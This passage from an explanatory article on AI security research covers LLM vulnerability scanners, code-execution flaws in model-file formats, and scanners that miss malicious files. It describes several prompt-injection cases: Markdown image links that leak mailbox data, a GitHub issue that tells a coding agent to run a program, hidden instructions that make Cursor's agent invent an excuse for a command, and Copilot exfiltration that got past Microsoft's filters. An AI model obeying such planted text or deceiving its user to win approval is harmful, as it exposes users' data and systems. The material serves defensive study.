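| PySeType | 87% | 87% | 78% | 78% |

Vulnhuntr did badly on the older flaws, where about half its alerts were wrong. It found four of the nine recent flaws, while Bandit found three and CodeQL two, but nine flaws are too few to rank the tools. Wang and colleagues then used PySeType to find 15 new flaws in popular projects. CodeQL detected nine of these and Vulnhuntr only one. This comparison favours PySeType because it leaves out any flaws that only the other tools could have found.

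Vulnhuntr's confidence score can mean little. In one project, it reported a path traversal flaw in a function that didn't exist and gave it a 9, the same score as the real flaw in gpt_academic. In another, the model correctly flagged a function at first, but then moved on to a harmless one and finally cleared both.

These results probably understate what Vulnhuntr could do for McInerney. Wang and colleagues apparently ran it on Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. But Protect AI recommends Claude, and could not get open models to structure their answers correctly. Wang and colleagues had to modify Vulnhuntr to handle badly formatted replies. They were also comparing it with their own tool.

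Even Protect AI's own documentation includes an unconvincing example. The documentation presents the model's report on Ragflow, which has a confidence score of 8, as a case of a remote code execution flaw that has since been fixed. The server used text from the user to look up an entry in a Python dictionary, a table of named items, and according to the report, an attacker could put a command in that text and have it run. Looking up a word in a dictionary doesn't normally run it, so the server should fail to find the entry. There may have been a real flaw in nearby code.

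McInerney insisted that users shouldn't trust the score. In his guide he tells them, in capitals, not to paste a report into a message to the maintainer, and to confirm first that the attack works on a running copy. Maintainers resent unchecked reports and may reject the sender's later ones. He also recommended running Vulnhuntr several times on the same project, because the results vary. He thought even a wrong report could point to code worth reading, which is a more modest use than the "click of a button" in the talk's title.

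Vulnhuntr works only on Python, and it can fail to follow the code in projects that mix Python heavily with another language. Protect AI said that more prompts could extend it to other types of flaw but would make it slower. The documentation warns of "hefty bills", since the tool puts as much code as it can into the context window. McInerney advised starting with particular files, which saves money and gives better results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an average scan took four to seven minutes, while CodeQL and Bandit took seconds. The scan would have cost two to four cents at the prices of a cheap Chinese model, and more with Claude.

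By the time McInerney wrote the guide, the easy-to-find flaws on huntr were running out. He warned that others had probably already scanned the best targets, and suggested setting an alert for new projects so that readers could scan them first.

### Replacing the confidence score with proof

False positives are a problem even for a very accurate model, because most code is safe. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) made this point in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, presented at the Black Hat conference for XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for penetration testing. Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw and a model judges 99% of functions correctly. Out of 100,000 functions, it will flag 99 of the 100 flawed ones but also 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about one alert in eleven is real.

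XBOW's answer was to have ordinary code, rather than the model, check whether a flaw was real. The agent has to provide evidence that its attack worked, and the code, which uses no AI, verifies it. For a flaw that exposes files, for instance, a program could hide a random string on the server and check whether the agent can produce it. The agent can then make any number of attempts without creating more work for people. Black Hat's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) reports that XBOW tested thousands of web applications this way and found more than 200 zero-days. In effect, XBOW automated the check that McInerney's users had to do by hand. The check is harder to automate for access-control flaws, because a program would have to know which users are supposed to see what.

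FENRIR, from the security company Trend Micro, is closer to Vulnhuntr in its targets and methods. It looks for flaws in AI software. According to [un]prompted's *FENRIR* (2026), conventional static analysis picks out suspicious code, a language model discards the weak candidates, and a second round of model analysis examines the rest in depth. The system then uses confidence scores to decide which findings people should review. Since mid-2025 it has found more than 100 vulnerabilities, and maintainers have patched 21 that received CVE numbers. Generic prompts and too little context had failed, much as McInerney and Salvati had found. Full automation had also failed, because of false positives.

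Starting with a conventional scanner helps only if something can sort through its output. *Flaw And Order* (Kosman, 2025) reports 36,361 CodeQL alerts for the Linux kernel and 46,589 for the video software FFmpeg, far more than people could review. It proposes combining static analysis with a language model.

The start-up AISLE has reported the most impressive numbers. Krivka and Vlcek (2026), in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, report that its system of AI agents found 12 zero-days in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. One had a severity of 9.8. Within six months, they report, the system had found and verified more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including 133 with CVE numbers, and its false positive rate was below 5%. OpenSSL is written mainly in C, so Vulnhuntr couldn't have analysed it. Like Protect AI's figures in 2024, AISLE's come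 from the company itself, but OpenSSL is a much harder target than a new AI project that hardly anyone has tested.

The disagreement between Aitel and the two speakers has continued as a debate over whether the model or the software around it contributes more to the results. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) argues for the software. It describes a workflow that used models anyone could buy or download to reproduce well-known discoveries by the most advanced models, such as a 1998 flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In the model's favour, general coding agents now do well without a specialised engine like Vulnhuntr's. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a success rate of 84.5% for Claude Code, running the open model GLM-5.3, on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce real vulnerabilities. Reproducing a known flaw is easier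 than finding a new one, but Aitel seems to have been right that carefully designed prompts would matter less as models improved.

McInerney's current employer, Palo Alto Networks, relies on both. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system that runs several leading models inside the company's own software to find, validate and report flaws in open-source projects.

False positives remain the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found many vulnerabilities, it reported that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the severity ratings they checked. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model flagged safe code. It added that other researchers had seen similar models find nearly every real bug but also report plausible but nonexistent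 ones in code that was already fixed.

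## 2025: model files, agents and where he saw AI security heading

By the time McInerney and Salvati were promoting Vulnhuntr, huntr had begun paying for reports of flaws in model files, which people use to save, share and load trained models. McInerney wrote huntr's guide to finding these flaws, *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats*. He called model files an overlooked target because "everyone focuses on API security and web vulnerabilities", the areas where he had been telling people to look.

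### How a model file can run hidden code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A program also needs to know how to arrange them, and many Python programmers save both with pickle, a format built into the language that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and loading the file carries them out. *BC-Breaking Change*, from the developers of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, explains that those instructions can import a function and run it. A legitimate file uses this to assemble the model, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands with the user's permissions before the model has made any predictions.

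Security researchers have long known this. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) quotes the warning in Python's documentation, "Only unpickle data you trust." That advice is hard to follow for people who routinely download models from strangers.

The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based model files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of the machine. Code hidden in a pickle file can instead tamper with the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes one such technique, Sleepy Pickle, which alters the model to harm the people who later use it.

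### McInerney's guide and the new bounties

McInerney chose three examples that didn't depend on pickle. The first was GGUF, a format for storing language models. A GGUF file begins with a header that includes the number of descriptive entries that follow. The loading program multiplies this number by the size of one entry to work out how much memory to reserve. If an attacker enters a very large number, the result can exceed what the computer can represent and wrap round to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it, which may let the attacker take control. The attack doesn't need Python code in the file, because the mistake is in the program that reads it.

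His second example was Keras, a library whose models can include "Lambda layers", steps that contain the programmer's own Python code. He advised treating a model with these layers like a script if it comes from an untrusted source. The third was ONNX, which describes a model as a series of standard operations but also permits custom ones. He compared loading custom operations to running a compiled program. The comparison makes ONNX sound riskier than it usually is, because the code for a custom operation normally comes from a separate library that the user also has to install.

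On the podcast, McInerney had told beginners to leave memory errors until later. Now he suggested they start with a library they knew, change the size fields in a legitimate model file and see whether the loader crashed. He also recommended fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many malformed files.

In *New top bounty*, huntr offered up to $3,000 for a flaw in a model format but only $1,500 for pickle, presumably because pickle's dangers were already well known. It also wanted backdoors, meaning malicious behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Since the programme was in beta, huntr couldn't promise hunters a CVE, the reward McInerney had said looked so good on a résumé. Protect AI also had a commercial interest, as it sold Guardian, a scanner for model files.

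### What safer formats leave exposed

The danger McInerney described was real, and developers have since made loading model files safer. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded only the weights by default. This restricted loader still reads pickle, but it accepts little besides arrays of numbers and simple values, and it blocks imports of other functions. Hugging Face's libraries use Safetensors by default, which stores only arrays of numbers and some descriptive text. According to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, people who publish models only as pickle files can now expect others to treat them as outdated.

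Neither change removes the need for trust. A file of weights is useless without the code that defines the model, and users who copy that code from a stranger face the same risk as before. PyTorch's restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *PyTorch* records a way to run programs through it, CVE-2025-32434. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records a memory error, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that might allow the same.

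The most thorough outside study, from the Politecnico di Milano, is *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). It examined two formats presented as safe ways to store a whole model, Keras's own format and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for another library, scikit-learn. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format with no executable instructions. The researchers still found six previously unknown flaws, three in each format, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code.

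The Keras flaws show how this happens. The text in a Keras file names the functions that make up the model's layers. Keras hardly checked these functions, so an attacker could list one that runs system commands. The fix limited Keras to functions from a short list of trusted modules, mainly its own. The researchers then found a function inside Keras that switches off "safe mode", the setting meant to block dangerous files, and wrote a model that called it while loading. Their third attack was easier still, because Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user loaded a file in its older format.

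Google's security team initially declined to fix that last flaw. It told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, and that "models are code". Keras's maintainers fixed the flaw anyway.

| Format or setting | How it limits what a file can do | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | It doesn't | Any file can run code during loading |
| PyTorch, weights only | Accepts arrays of numbers and simple values | Flaws in the loader; model code from elsewhere |
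| Safetensors | Stores arrays of numbers and descriptive text | Model code from elsewhere |
| Keras, safe mode | Describes the model in text and blocks embedded code | Flaws in the checks on what the text may name |
| Skops | Makes the user approve unfamiliar components | Flaws in the checks; careless approval |
| ONNX | Offers a limited set of operations | Separate libraries that add operations |
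| GGUF | Stores weights and descriptive entries | Memory errors in the loader |

Scanners such as Guardian are supposed to catch attacks that the file formats don't block. Digregorio and colleagues tested this several weeks after the flaws became public by uploading their attacks, with permission, to Hugging Face, where Guardian and several other scanners check new files. Guardian caught the first Keras attack, for which Protect AI had already added a rule. It also flagged harmless Lambda layers as suspicious and passed a malicious one. It reported "No issue" for two malicious Skops files, although it had no rules for Skops, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". A scanner from the rival company JFrog caught the malicious Lambda layers but missed the first Keras attack.

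These results are a reason to be cautious about Protect AI's own figures. By April 2025 the company had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Many of these issues may be in harmless files that have a feature an attacker could abuse. An earlier three-month study of the site found 91 malicious models, far fewer but enough to show that the threat exists.

Reassuring names also affect how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and asked how comfortable they would be running various pieces of loading code. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried about hidden code. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight still worried, although safe mode does not rule out hidden code. The difference is large, though the sample is small.

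### The 2025 podcasts

On 24 February 2025, McInerney hosted *AI Vulnerabilities*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, with Sierra Haex, with whom he had found the flaws in Ray. The episode's description lists the machine-learning supply chain, the risks of Ray and of untested model files, and how traditional security measures apply to newer threats. McInerney and Haex also discussed open models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text.

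Open models raise the same security concerns as model files and Ray. A company that pays for access to someone else's model only sends requests to it, but one that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines has to load the files safely and secure the servers.

That spring McInerney and Salvati did a two-part interview with Gavin Klondike. In The MLSecOps Podcast's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Klondike discussed misconceptions about prompt injection, poor security practice in machine-learning operations, and data theft through Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

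An attacker can use Markdown to make a chatbot leak private information. Suppose a chatbot can read a user's email. The attacker sends the user an email instructing the chatbot to include an image from the attacker's server in its reply, and to put private information from the mailbox into the image's web address. When the user's browser requests the image to display it, the request delivers the information to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects examples of such attacks, noted one against Anthropic's Claude in 2026. He had been impressed by the design of Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which was meant to prevent such leaks, but Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

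The second part, The MLSecOps Podcast's *Autonomous Agents Beyond the Hype* (2025), came out on 14 May and covered how agents work, how attackers can reach them, and how to defend them. Klondike's defences included "least-privilege" APIs, which give an agent only the access its job requires. For instance, an agent that answers questions about orders might be able to look up an order but not issue a refund. He also covered out-of-band authentication, in which a person confirms an action through a separate channel, such as a phone, so that text an attacker slips into the agent's input can't fake the confirmation.

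Others have since given similar advice. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge's top recommendations were least privilege and keeping powerful permissions separate, followed by running agents in an isolated environment where possible. He considered filters on the model useful but imperfect, and wanted a person to approve anything irreversible.

### Can an attacker get in through the model?

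When McInerney said in 2024 that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM", he had in mind a customer service chatbot rather than an agent that needs all these precautions. The chatbot only takes in and produces text. An attacker may manipulate it into saying something false or embarrassing, but nothing on the company's network acts on the reply.

In their August 2025 Black Hat talk, *From Prompts to Pwns*, Becca Lynch and Rich Harang, who test AI systems for the chip company NVIDIA, explained that an attack must meet two conditions. Attackers have to get their text to the model, and the model's output has to set off something harmful further on. The customer service chatbot meets the first condition but generally not the second. Once a company gives the model tools, both conditions can hold, because the model's output can become a command that another program carries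 out.

One of their examples was a flaw in PandasAI, a program that lets people ask questions about tables of data in everyday language. The model turns each question into Python code, which PandasAI ran on the machine hosting it. An attacker could therefore run malicious code on the server by wording a question so that the model wrote it. The flaw's number, CVE-2024-12366, dates from 2024, the year McInerney made his remark, so an exception to the remark already existed that year.

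Lynch and Harang also demonstrated an attack that required no direct contact with the model. Anyone can report a problem to an open-source project on GitHub, and the two wrote a report containing instructions to download and run a program. If a developer then asked an agent to help with the project's open problems, the agent would read the report and might follow the instructions on the developer's machine.

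Having a person approve each command helps only if the person notices the danger. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, prompts the user for approval before running a command. Lynch and Harang hid instructions in a file of coding guidelines, using invisible characters. They directed the agent to invent an excuse for the attacker's command and run it along with a harmless one.

They advised designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to limit its consequences. They also warned that people probably have more "tools" than they think. The Markdown leak is an example, because a browser that automatically loads images acts on the model's output even if the chatbot can only write text.

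These were demonstrations by researchers, but similar flaws have turned up in major products. In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs reported CVE-2025-32711 to Microsoft. According to Willison, an attacker could get instructions into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and email, and make it put private data into a Markdown link. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's filters for detecting prompt injection. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

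The Copilot flaw exposed data but didn't give the attacker control of the network, so it doesn't strictly contradict McInerney, though that distinction matters little to a company that loses its confidential documents. Salvati had allowed for an exception where someone had "really messed up", but Copilot was reading a company's private data and answering questions about it, roughly as Microsoft had built it to do.

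The best evidence for McInerney's view comes from GitLab. Julie Davila, who leads product security there, said in the abstract for a 2026 SANS keynote that her team had found two critical flaws in GitLab's AI agent platform. Both allowed remote code execution, and neither involved prompt injection. They were in the software that connects the system's parts and handles tasks such as storing passwords and passing data between agents. She summed up the problem as "Old bug classes, new topology", which is close to what McInerney had been arguing since 2023.

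One of the two may be CVE-2026-1868, a critical flaw that GitLab fixed in its AI Gateway. When the gateway filled in templates, it treated text from users as part of the template instead of as data. A logged-in user could exploit this with a malicious definition for an agent's workflow. huntr members had reported a template flaw in MLflow more than two years earlier.

Davila's account shows that an agent platform can have serious flaws of the older kind, but two flaws at one company can't show which kind attackers will use more. The two kinds also overlap. Lynch and Harang themselves noted that most AI vulnerabilities do real damage only when combined with an ordinary one. In the PandasAI flaw, for example, the attacker used prompt injection to get malicious code written, but the damage came from running untrusted code on the server, a mistake familiar to penetration testers.

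A talk for OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, includes an even clearer case. The speaker examined seven platforms for building automated workflows, including Langflow, in which Vulnhuntr had also found flaws. Some weaknesses were of the kind McInerney had predicted, such as APIs that let anyone run commands without logging in. One platform also ran a model's raw output as code. In the final demonstration, an attacker with no account took over a server with a single prompt injection. Some vendors replied that the software was meant to run code and that whoever installed it was responsible for security, much as Anyscale had said about Ray in 2023.
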